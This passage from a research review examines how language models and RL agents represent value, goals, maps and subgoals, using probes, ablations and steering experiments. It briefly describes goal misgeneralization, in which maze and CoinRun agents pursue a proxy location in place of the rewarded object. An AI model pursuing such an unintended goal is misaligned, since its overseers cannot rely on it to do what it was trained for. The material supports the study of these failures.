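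The memory tokens also suggest a gap in the search inside Llama. In the mazes, a researcher examining only the query token would have found values near the reward but missed the tags elsewhere. Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama at one kind of token in each task. In the two-step game, this was the word just before a choice. They would have missed any credit that Llama stored elsewhere, for example at the words that report the points.

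## Do language models represent the value of their options, and do they act on it?

In the games where Demircan and colleagues found TD-like features in Llama, the prompt reported points after every choice. A language model solving a maths problem or shopping on a website usually gets no points along the way. If it uses values at all, it has to estimate for itself how likely its present course is to succeed. Two groups have found information in language models that predicts success, but it is less clear whether the models use that information as a value.

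### A probe that predicts success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. They trained a probe on the residual stream at one layer to estimate this value. The probe is a small network with 1,024 hidden units, unlike the linear probes described earlier.

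The probe learns by TD learning from answers that the model has already written. Let s_t be the text after t tokens of the answer and V the probe's estimate. The error at each token is

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

with γ = 0.99999, so there is almost no discounting. At the end, the error is r − V(s_T), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. This forces the estimates to be consistent from one token to the next, while a probe trained only on the final result could rely on fixed properties of the question. The TD learning takes place in the probe, so it says nothing about whether the language model computes TD errors.

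Xu and colleagues then pruned the probe. They call each number in the residual stream vector a neuron, although "coordinate" is more precise. For each coordinate, they added up the absolute values of the probe's weights, then removed the coordinates with the smallest totals. The probe's accuracy hardly changed even when it used only about 1% of the coordinates. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons.

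The main test is how well each method predicts, before the model has written any of its answer, whether the answer will be right. The measure is AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67, a linear probe on all the coordinates averaged 0.60, and asking the model for its confidence averaged 0.52.

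Question length, which requires no access to the model, gave an average AUC of 0.62. In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both sets of questions. At this stage, the probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard the question looks. At the end of a finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe could use the model's whole solution.

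The pruning shows that a few coordinates are enough to predict success. Many other subsets might predict it equally well, so the removed coordinates may also contain the information.

### Jumps between paragraphs

If the value of an answer changes as the model writes, the changes should behave like TD errors. To measure these changes, Xu and colleagues split answers into paragraphs, had the model write several new continuations from the end of each paragraph, and calculated the share that reached the right answer. The change in this share from one paragraph to the next is the TD error, again with almost no discounting.

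Suppose 3 of 10 continuations succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it. The TD error is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the paragraph probably contained an important step. If the next paragraph contains a mistake and only 2 of 10 continuations then succeed, the TD error is −0.6.

A second probe learned to predict these errors from the model's activations, averaged over each paragraph. After the same kind of pruning, a small set of coordinates again did about as well as the full vector. Xu and colleagues call these coordinates dopamine neurons, after the cells whose activity resembles a TD error in animals. They use the name as an analogy and don't claim a biological correspondence.

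The researchers show four answers in which one such coordinate, number 1517 in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step and dips where it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is weaker than these examples suggest. Even when the researchers used only paragraphs where the estimated chance of success had changed by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors (1 would be a perfect match) averaged 0.28 over the layers of a 7-billion-weight model. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15.

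The signal is still useful. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each next paragraph and used the probe to pick one. This solved 72.3% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% for random picks and 67.3% when the model itself estimated the candidates' chances. A program outside the model makes the choice, so the gain doesn't show that the model uses the same signal when it writes normally.

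### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reward, which normally solves 75.2% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500. The table shows the percentage it solved when they set the value neurons, or the same number of other coordinates, to zero.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Chosen by a next-token probe | Chosen by Wanda |
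|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The next-token probe had the same design and pruning as the value probe but was trained to predict the next token instead of success. The two probes selected almost entirely different coordinates, and removing those chosen by the next-token probe did not hurt performance. Selecting coordinates with a probe is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. Wanda, a standard pruning method, uses the sizes of weights and activations and no information about reward, yet removing the coordinates it chose in layer 3 still lowered the model's performance by 27 percentage points.

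Xu and colleagues also asked whether the damage was specific to reasoning. They removed the value neurons in layer 2 and tested the model on three sets of reasoning problems and two sets of factual questions.

| Test | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
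| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

They tentatively suggest that the coordinates may be specifically related to reward. But answers to maths problems are much longer than answers to factual questions, which leaves more chances for an error. If the damage gave the model a 2% chance at every step of making an error that ruins the answer, a 50-step solution would avoid such errors only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and a one-step answer 98% of the time. The same contrast could then appear whatever the coordinates encode.

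*Less is MoE* (2026) provides a precedent in a different kind of model. It reports that zeroing 12 internal dimensions of Qwen1.5-MoE cut its GSM8K score from 35.9% to 0.8% but left its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests largely unaffected. These dimensions had unusually large activations and were chosen without a value probe.

### Why a collapse does not show that a coordinate encodes value

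Some coordinates in language models have far larger activations than the rest. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), such outliers in the layers' outputs occur in a few fixed coordinates, from the early layers onwards. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons may overlap with such coordinates. They also haven't established whether probes trained on different answers would select the same neurons. For both reasons, they call their removal experiments preliminary.

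Removing a very large activation can damage a model even if that activation carries no information. Before each attention or MLP step, models such as Qwen divide the residual stream vector by its typical size (the root mean square of its numbers). If the vector is (100, 1, 1, 1), this size is about 50, and the three small numbers become 0.02. If a researcher zeroes the 100, the typical size falls to 0.87 and the small numbers become 1.15. The next step receives these three inputs at about 58 times their normal size, even if the 100 was the same for every question.

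The risk depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in a Llama model but report removal experiments only for a Qwen2.5 model, where outliers are a greater concern. Removing the value neurons from the Llama model would be an informative next test.

The paper reports one direct check of the outlier explanation, in layer 2. Removing coordinates chosen for their massive activations left the MATH500 score at 76.0%, while removing "rogue dimensions", another kind of outlier, reduced it to 65.8%. Removing value neurons reduced it much further, to 37.0%, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the outlier explanation. But the worst collapse was in layer 5, which the check did not cover.

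The positions of the value neurons are also inconclusive. The researchers selected 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen model and in a version trained by reward. Of the coordinates selected in either model, 28% were selected in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. A reward system that the model had before this training would produce such an overlap, but so would outliers that stay in the same places.

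A coordinate can also be important because it does something other than represent value. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models to a default of predicting common words. If the value neurons held only an estimate of success, it would be odd for a model without them to solve only 1.2% of its problems, since a person who can't tell how well a calculation is going can usually still calculate.

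Xu and colleagues also found that removing value neurons in earlier layers of a larger model changed the timing of coordinate 1517's peaks and dips, while removing random coordinates did not. This fits a connected reward system, but the removal could also have disrupted the model's reasoning in general, which would change many later coordinates. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but they don't report what it found.

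A more specific test would leave the coordinates active and shift them within their normal range. If they encode value, raising them should make the model act as though its answer were going well, for example by checking it less. *How's it going?*, a post on research at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes a similar test on a direction instead of single coordinates. The researchers trained language models in a maze of emoji, where some emoji earned rewards and others penalties. They extracted directions from the activations before good and bad moves.

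The resulting axis also separated right from wrong answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Steering along it changed the models' sentiment, confidence, refusals and tendency to backtrack, including in models that had never seen the maze. This is better evidence of a signal for how well things are going, because the effects match what such a signal should do. But a reader asked whether the axis tracks the total reward of a path, which a value would have to predict, and the post's author didn't know.

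### Values for moves and for products

To decide what to do next, an agent has to compare the values of its options; a single value for its present state isn't enough. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) used two environments to look for these action values in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

In the first, the agent has to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid within 24 steps. It sees only the four squares next to it, but every prompt lists all the free and blocked squares it has found so far. The value of a move is

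V(s, a) = −d(s_a, goal)

where s_a is the square the move leads to and d is the length of the shortest known route from there, treating unexplored squares as free. This is the value for an agent that would follow the best route afterwards, which these models often don't. The larger Qwen model reached the goal on 58.1% of maps and the smaller one on only 12.6%.

The second environment, WebShop, is a simulated online shop. The agent receives an instruction, for example to find a streaming media player with certain features for less than $340. It can search, click on products and buy one. Its reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the purchase matches the instruction. WebShop has no map from which to calculate values, so Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on each candidate product by having the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the rewards. Unlike the values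 in the grid, these depend on what the model itself would do next.

In both environments, linear probes read the model's activations before it began its reply. In the grid, the probe took the vector at the last prompt token and estimated the value of each of the four moves. In the shop, it compared the vectors at two product codes and predicted which product would lead to the higher reward.

### One looping episode

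The agents often move in loops. In the grid, 81.2% of the smaller Qwen model's episodes and 41.6% of the larger one's contained a loop of the form A, B, A, B. Luo and colleagues give an example from an ordinary episode that shows how this can happen. The agent starts at [1, 0], in the second column of the bottom row, and the goal is straight above it at [1, 4]. It moves up to [1, 1] and discovers that the next square up, [1, 2], is blocked. It then moves right to [2, 1].

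Suppose the square above it there is free. The agent now has these options:

| Move | New square | Distance ignoring obstacles | Shortest known route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | [2, 2] | 3 | 3 |
| Left | [1, 1] | 3 | 5 |
| Right | [3, 1] | 5 | 5 |
| Down | [2, 0] | 5 | 5 |

Up is the best move. Moving left takes the agent back to [1, 1], the square below the obstacle. It can't move up from there, so it moves right again and faces the same choice as before. An agent that ignores the obstacle would rate left and up equally.

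The example prompts list the explored squares but not the agent's past moves, so once the agent stops discovering new squares, it gets the same prompt every time it returns to [2, 1]. If it always takes its most probable move, it will keep going left until it runs out of steps.

The agent could have gone left for several reasons. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies agents in another grid, distinguishes a wrong belief about the state, a preference for the wrong outcome, and an action inconsistent with the information the agent has. In this episode, the agent might have failed to register the blocked square, registered it but misjudged the route, or had the right values of −3 for up and −5 for left but not used them.

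### The probe is right and the model is wrong

Luo and colleagues argue for the last of these. At each decision, they checked whether the model chose the best option and whether the probe ranked that option first.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only the model right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
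| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of decisions, while the reverse almost never happened. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. Loops may inflate the figures, because an agent stuck between two squares can repeat the same mistake many times.

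In the shop, the smaller Qwen model chose the better product in 48% of the cases where the probe was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The larger one did so in 50% and 48%. If the choices depended much on the ranking that the probe reads, the models should have done clearly better when that ranking was correct. The test leaves out easy decisions, though, because Luo and colleagues used only pages where the model's choice of product varied across repeated samples.

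### Two ways to change the decision

If a model represents the right values but doesn't use them, strengthening those values might correct its choice. Luo and colleagues first tried steering along the probe's direction. In the grid, they calculated the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's estimate for the better move and lower it for the worse one by the desired amounts. Applying this change had little effect on the model's choices in any layer. Larger changes along the same direction worked in some layers, but not consistently.

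Their second method, Natural Value Transport (NVT), starts from changes in activations that occur when values differ. In the grid, they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was marked as blocked in one and free in the other. For each pair, they recorded the difference in activations, Δh, and the differences in the four distances that the probe decoded, Δv. They then found the matrix B that minimises

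Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of B small. To steer, they choose a desired change in value, δv, and add Bδv to the activations. In the shop, the pairs are two products on the same page, and Δv is the difference between their average rewards.

The probe's direction is the one that changes the probe's estimate most for a given amount of steering, whereas NVT estimates how all the activations tend to differ when values differ. Suppose a layer has two activations, and an action that is better by 1 usually changes them by (1, 4). The second activation also varies for many unrelated reasons, so the probe uses only the first, with w = (1, 0). Suppose also that the next layer uses only the second. Steering along w then adds (1, 0), which raises the probe's estimate but doesn't change the choice. Adding (1, 4) changes both the estimate and the choice.

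*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives another example of a readable direction that doesn't do what its label suggests. At one stage of training, a small language model chose the right name in a sentence less often than chance. The researchers could decode whether a name had already appeared, and they tested whether this signal caused the errors by subtracting it. If it did, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 31.7% to 23.0% as they subtracted more of the signal.

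With NVT, the models' preferences shifted towards the option the probe favoured, most consistently in later layers. Neither random changes of the same size nor a shuffled control consistently reproduced this pattern, which suggests that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. For the shuffled control, Luo and colleagues shuffled the pairs of value and activation differences in the grid, and the entries of the steering vector in the shop.

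Luo and colleagues then let the probe choose the better option during whole episodes and used NVT to push the model towards it.

| Environment and model | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 14% success | 30% success | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% success | 64% success | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 59% success | 68% success | 37.3% |
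| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 reward | 0.501 reward | 42.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 reward | 0.458 reward | 16.5% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 reward | 0.452 reward | 55.1% |

In the shop, the larger Qwen model's reward rose by 0.094, about a quarter of its original value. In the grid, the share of the smaller Qwen model's episodes that contained loops fell from 85% to 64%. Some of the success in the grid may instead come from a rule the researchers added: when a model proposed a move into a known obstacle, they replaced it with the valid move the probe scored highest.

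The steering was also much stronger than the name "natural" suggests. In the grid, a strength of 1 corresponds to changing the gap between two moves by one step. Both Qwen models needed a strength of 12.5, so correcting the choice in the looping episode would mean steering for a change of 12.5 steps when the real difference is two.

### An unused value or a decoded map?

The four-way table shows that a probe can compute the best move from the model's activations. The model may also compute the best move but not use it when choosing what to do. Alternatively, the activations may encode only information such as the model's position, the goal and the blocked squares, which the probe has learned to combine.

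Other linear probes decoded the state of each of the 25 squares from the same vector with 96% to 98% accuracy in the two larger models, and decoded the entire map correctly 72% to 80% of the time across all three. So most mistakes probably don't come from failing to register obstacles, and the vector contains much of the information a value probe would need. In the looping episode, a probe would rank the moves correctly if it started from the distances that ignore obstacles and increased the distance for any square with a known obstacle between it and the goal.

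The best evidence that the models do more than store the map comes from squares where an obstacle forces a detour. Luo and colleagues trained a probe to estimate the distance to the goal from every square on the grid at once. On detour squares, its estimates were far more accurate than distances calculated by ignoring obstacles, and they improved in the middle and later layers. Route lengths are also hard to calculate by adding a separate penalty for each obstacle. If there are two shortest routes, blocking either one alone doesn't change the distance, but blocking both increases it. A linear probe can capture this only if the activations already combine information about the two obstacles in some way.

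However, even random weights can produce such combinations, and on a 5-by-5 grid most detours may be simple enough to approximate without them. The only baseline for values in the grid is the distance ignoring obstacles, which is easy to outperform wherever obstacles matter. When Bush and colleagues looked for plans in Sokoban, they also trained probes on the raw board. The equivalent here would be a probe trained on the coordinates and blocked squares given in the prompt. If it ranked the moves as well as the existing probe does, there would be little reason to think the model represents their value.

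In the shop, the probe also has an advantage over the model, because it was trained on the average rewards of many product pages, whereas the model never received those rewards as feedback. The probe may therefore rely on product features that predict reward but that the model represents for other reasons. Luo and colleagues compared the probe with a measure of how many important words the product description shares with the instruction. This is a strong baseline, but it misses other clues, such as whether the price is under the limit.

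The steering results are compatible with both explanations. If the probe had found the quantity the model uses to choose, steering along its direction should have worked better. NVT did work, but marking a square as blocked changes the map as well as the value of a move, and perhaps also a simple tendency to avoid that square. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that value may not be the only difference between their paired prompts. NVT may therefore work by giving the model the information that a route is blocked, without the model comparing values.

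*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) answers a similar objection about belief probes, that the model's actions may depend on some other representation the probe misses. The paper argues that if the model contains an accurate, easily readable estimate and its actions don't fully exploit it, the model is still failing to use available information. It also finds the same gap when the models state their beliefs in words.

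The first reply applies only partly to the grid. The models clearly fail to make full use of the information they have, but the prompt already contains everything needed to find the best move, so this would be true even if they had never computed a value. The second reply suggests a better test. Before each move, a researcher could ask the model how far each neighbouring square is from the goal. If the model at [2, 1] answered "three steps" for up and "five" for left, and then went left, it would have produced the values itself but failed to act on them.

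## How do agents represent goals, surroundings and subgoals?

In Luo and colleagues' grid, choosing a good move required knowing where the goal was and which squares were impassable. Longer tasks also require knowing which part to do next. Researchers have found activations that encode each kind of information. Editing these activations often changes what an agent does, but seldom gives full control over its behavior.

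### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to find a piece of cheese in mazes. In every training maze, the cheese was somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. These two goals had earned nearly the same reward in training, as with Hubinger and colleagues' red doors.

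Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for these goals inside the network. They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted 82.4% of the outcomes, so the agent's choice depended partly on the layout. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responds to cheese that looks close.

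About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and found 11 channels with positive activations at the location of the cheese. They then replaced those channels' activations with activations from other mazes. The agent's most probable move at the point where the routes separate changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

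The 40% is not a success rate, because a new location may lie in the same direction as the old one and require the same move. The 11% is more informative because it should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the location of the cheese. They must therefore also carry something else that affects the agent's moves.

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured their control over the agent as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to a target square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Even at 0.695, the agent would walk directly to a square ten steps away only about 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰),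 although it could still arrive after a detour.

Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to target. Moving the real cheese gave better control than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers didn't find.

They also tried steering with whole sets of activations. Subtracting the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding this difference had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner affected the agent only when they added it. Adding or subtracting a vector therefore doesn't seem to simply raise or lower how strongly the network pursues a goal.

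The 11 channels seem to represent where the cheese is, which is only part of having it as a goal. In one example, the researchers patched in activations that marked a place far from the corner, and the agent ignored that place, just as it often ignores real cheese that far from the corner. Some other part of the network must determine whether the agent pursues what the channels mark.

### Agents without such a channel, and goals that persist

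Not every agent tracks the object that earns its reward. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied agents in CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent can collect it just by heading for the end.

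The goal an agent acquires depends on its whole training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained 96 of these agents on a second object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

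They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

P(A rather than B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects in this consistent way.

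Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. After training on a second object, agents still valued features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new feature. For example, an agent that already valued crosses would learn less about red from a red cross.

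Brown and Young predicted many of these preferences by simulating how a few variables change during training. They defined these variables in their model of the agent's behaviour and didn't search for them inside the networks. It would be informative to follow the cheese-tracking channels in the same way through a second stage of training with a different target.

### Maps of mazes

To reach a goal, an agent also needs to know how the places around it connect. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each input listed the pairs of neighbouring squares with an open passage between them, in random order and separated by semicolons, followed by the start and the target. The network then had to write the path. The researchers studied two networks, Stan and Terry, with about 19 million weights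 each. Stan solved 96.6% of its mazes and Terry 94.3%. The two differ mainly in how they encode the position of each token in the text.

In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gather each passage at the semicolon that follows it. They attend one or three tokens back, where the two squares are. The path-finding transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied similarly copied each parent to the position of its child.

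Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer, then used small decision trees to find the features that indicated each passage. Terry had one feature per passage, while Stan used a general feature that was active at semicolons together with one specific to the passage. They then patched the attention heads and found that these features depended on the heads that seemed to gather the passages, so the results of the two methods supported each other.

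To test whether the networks use this map, Spies and colleagues switched features on or off at every semicolon. When they switched on the feature for a passage that didn't exist, the network could write a path through it. Switching features on worked better than switching them off. The researchers suggest the networks rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. Another possible reason is that later layers could still read a passage from the original list, which stays in the input after the passage's feature is switched off.

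In Stan, switching on an extra passage worked 35% of the time. Switching one off never worked, but Stan couldn't solve the mazes in those tests even without the edit. They included an additional passage to remove, which made the input longer than any in Stan's training. Stan could sometimes use an extra passage that the researchers added directly to its activations, so its difficulty seems to come from reading long inputs, and the map itself can hold more passages than the training mazes had.

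### A blurred map in GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models Luo and colleagues studied. The model saw a whole grid as text, with one token per square, and had to move to a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

The researchers trained a probe to predict what was on a square from the square's coordinates and the activations at one of the last tokens of the prompt. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. A probe that was a small neural network labelled about 75% of squares correctly before the model began its written reasoning, and about 60% afterwards.

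The probe usually labelled the true positions of the agent and the goal correctly, but it also gave those labels to several nearby squares. Its best single guess for each averaged less than two squares from the true position, even on the largest grids. It identified walls less reliably.

A linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the small network. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form, but the probe's design could also explain the gap. A linear probe adds one contribution from the activations to another from the coordinates, so the activations can only raise the score for "wall" by the same amount on every square. It therefore can't label square A as a wall and square B as open in one grid, then do the reverse in another, however the model stores its map. Luo and colleagues' linear probes for individual squares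 were far more accurate in the same model, though on smaller grids.

The decoded map seems to explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map. However, two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some of these matches would occur by chance. Over all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probe misses some of the information the model uses.

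The information that probes could decode changed as the model reasoned. A decoder trained to predict the model's next ten moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. But it was better at predicting five or more moves in a row before reasoning, when it got the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve this 0.1% of the time, although a decoder could also beat guessing by learning that routes often continue in a straight line. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the surroundings towards representing the next move. The grid remains in the prompt, so the model could still use it.

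The experiments don't show that the model uses the decoded map. Patching one layer at a time at the probed tokens had no effect on the model's moves. Only patching all layers at once changed them, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. A patch at those tokens might simply replace the input or the chosen move.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

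Probes can miss a map or exaggerate how well a network represents one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach that doesn't involve looking inside the network. They prove that an agent able to achieve enough different goals must have learned how its actions change the environment, and that anyone who can query the agent can extract this knowledge. The theorem makes these assumptions:

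- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The rules don't change over time, and the agent always observes the full state.
- The agent has at least two actions and never chooses between them at random.
- The agent accepts goals as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

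To extract the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, one offers the agent a series of bets and sees which side it takes. This probability is more basic than the successor representation, which also depends on the agent's policy.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a simple world of five squares in a row, where the agent can press "left" or "right". Pressing "right" on the middle square moves the agent one square with probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is. Suppose p is 0.7 but the researcher doesn't know this.

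The researcher tells the agent to make ten attempts to move right from the middle square, returning there after each success. Before starting, the agent must press "left" to bet that at most r attempts will succeed, or "right" to bet that more than r will. It achieves the goal if it wins the bet.

| r | Chance of r successes or fewer | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
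| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches from "right" to "left" between r = 6 and r = 7. The switch happens only if p is between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the researcher has measured p without seeing any attempts. With 100 attempts, the range would be about 0.01 wide. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the complete transition model.

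An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate P̂ less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. With δ = 0.5, meaning the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is still within about 0.09. What the agent must know therefore depends heavily on how long a sequence of subgoals it can complete. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be learned this way from an agent that is good only at goals one step away.

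They tested a version of the method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agent learned to complete longer sequences. Cifuentes later extended the theorem to agents that choose actions with some randomness or observe only part of the state. The model can still be recovered from an agent with random choices because a good enough agent must still prefer the better side of a bet when the difference is large.

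### Why the theorem doesn't locate the model

The method uses only the agent's choices, so it gives the same answer for any two agents that make the same choices, even if they work differently inside. An agent could store the last column of the table above, and the best moves for every other goal, in one long list. The researcher could still work out p from the agent's bets, even though the list contains no entry for p and the agent looks up its move without predicting anything. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights that act as a transition model.

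Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other purpose.

A defender could reply that no real network is a list of this kind, because the number of possible goals grows so fast with n that storing an answer for each would soon be impossible. A network that handles them all needs something more compact, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable but goes beyond the theorem, which requires only about n goals. The compact solution could also be a set of rules that gives the same answers as a transition model.

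The theorem doesn't cover most of the game-playing networks discussed so far either. The Sokoban agent, for example, always has the same goal and can't accept a bet. An agent may also have an accurate world model but plan badly with it, as some of Luo and colleagues' results might suggest. In that case, the method would underestimate what the agent knows, and a probe might measure it more accurately.

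### Subgoals in networks that learn by imitation

An agent may also represent its current subgoal, the part of the task it is working on. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues found such subgoals in networks that learned by predicting what other agents would do (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025).

In the first of two environments, an agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, and must visit certain colours in a certain order. It fails if it steps on the wrong colour or takes more than 100 moves. The task consists of subgoals, each of which is one of four fixed pairs of colours. In the second environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to walk to coloured areas by controlling the forces at its eight joints. Each of its subgoals is a single colour.

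The researchers recorded skilled agents doing these tasks and trained sequence models on the records, using a six-layer transformer for the grid and a recurrent network for the ant. The records contained observations and actions but no rewards or goals. The main training objective was to predict the next action. Many models also learned to predict the next observation, and some grid models that did very little observation prediction failed to develop useful subgoal representations.

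In the grid, a linear probe read the agent's current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% around the middle of the network. The probe became more confident as the agent moved, which makes sense because the first few moves towards one colour may also lead towards another. Decoding generally stayed strong up to the last layer, but it got worse near the output in models trained for longer.

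### A controller for each subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could make the model pursue a subgoal of their choice. They left its weights unchanged and inserted a linear controller between two layers:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the residual stream vector at the current step and U is a learned matrix. The researchers trained one matrix for each subgoal by having the controlled model predict the moves of skilled agents pursuing that subgoal.

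Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, but Ue depends on the current activations. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is positive when blue is to the agent's right and negative when it is to the left. The agent moves right when the second is positive and left when it is negative. A controller for "go to blue" could add the first activation to the second:

| Situation | Before | After | Move |
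|---|---|---|---|
| Blue is to the right | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | Right |
| Blue is to the left | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | Left |

The same matrix produces different moves in the two situations, so one controller can guide the agent all the way to a colour.

The researchers tested the controllers on tasks with new sequences of subgoals. The grid task had six subgoals instead of three, and none of its transitions between subgoals had occurred in training. The models completed these tasks with a high success rate when the researchers switched on the right controllers in the right order.

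Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, even though the probe could still read the subgoal in much later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a particular move. Few layers remain to act on a change made near the output. A researcher who relied on probe accuracy alone could therefore choose a poor layer for intervening.

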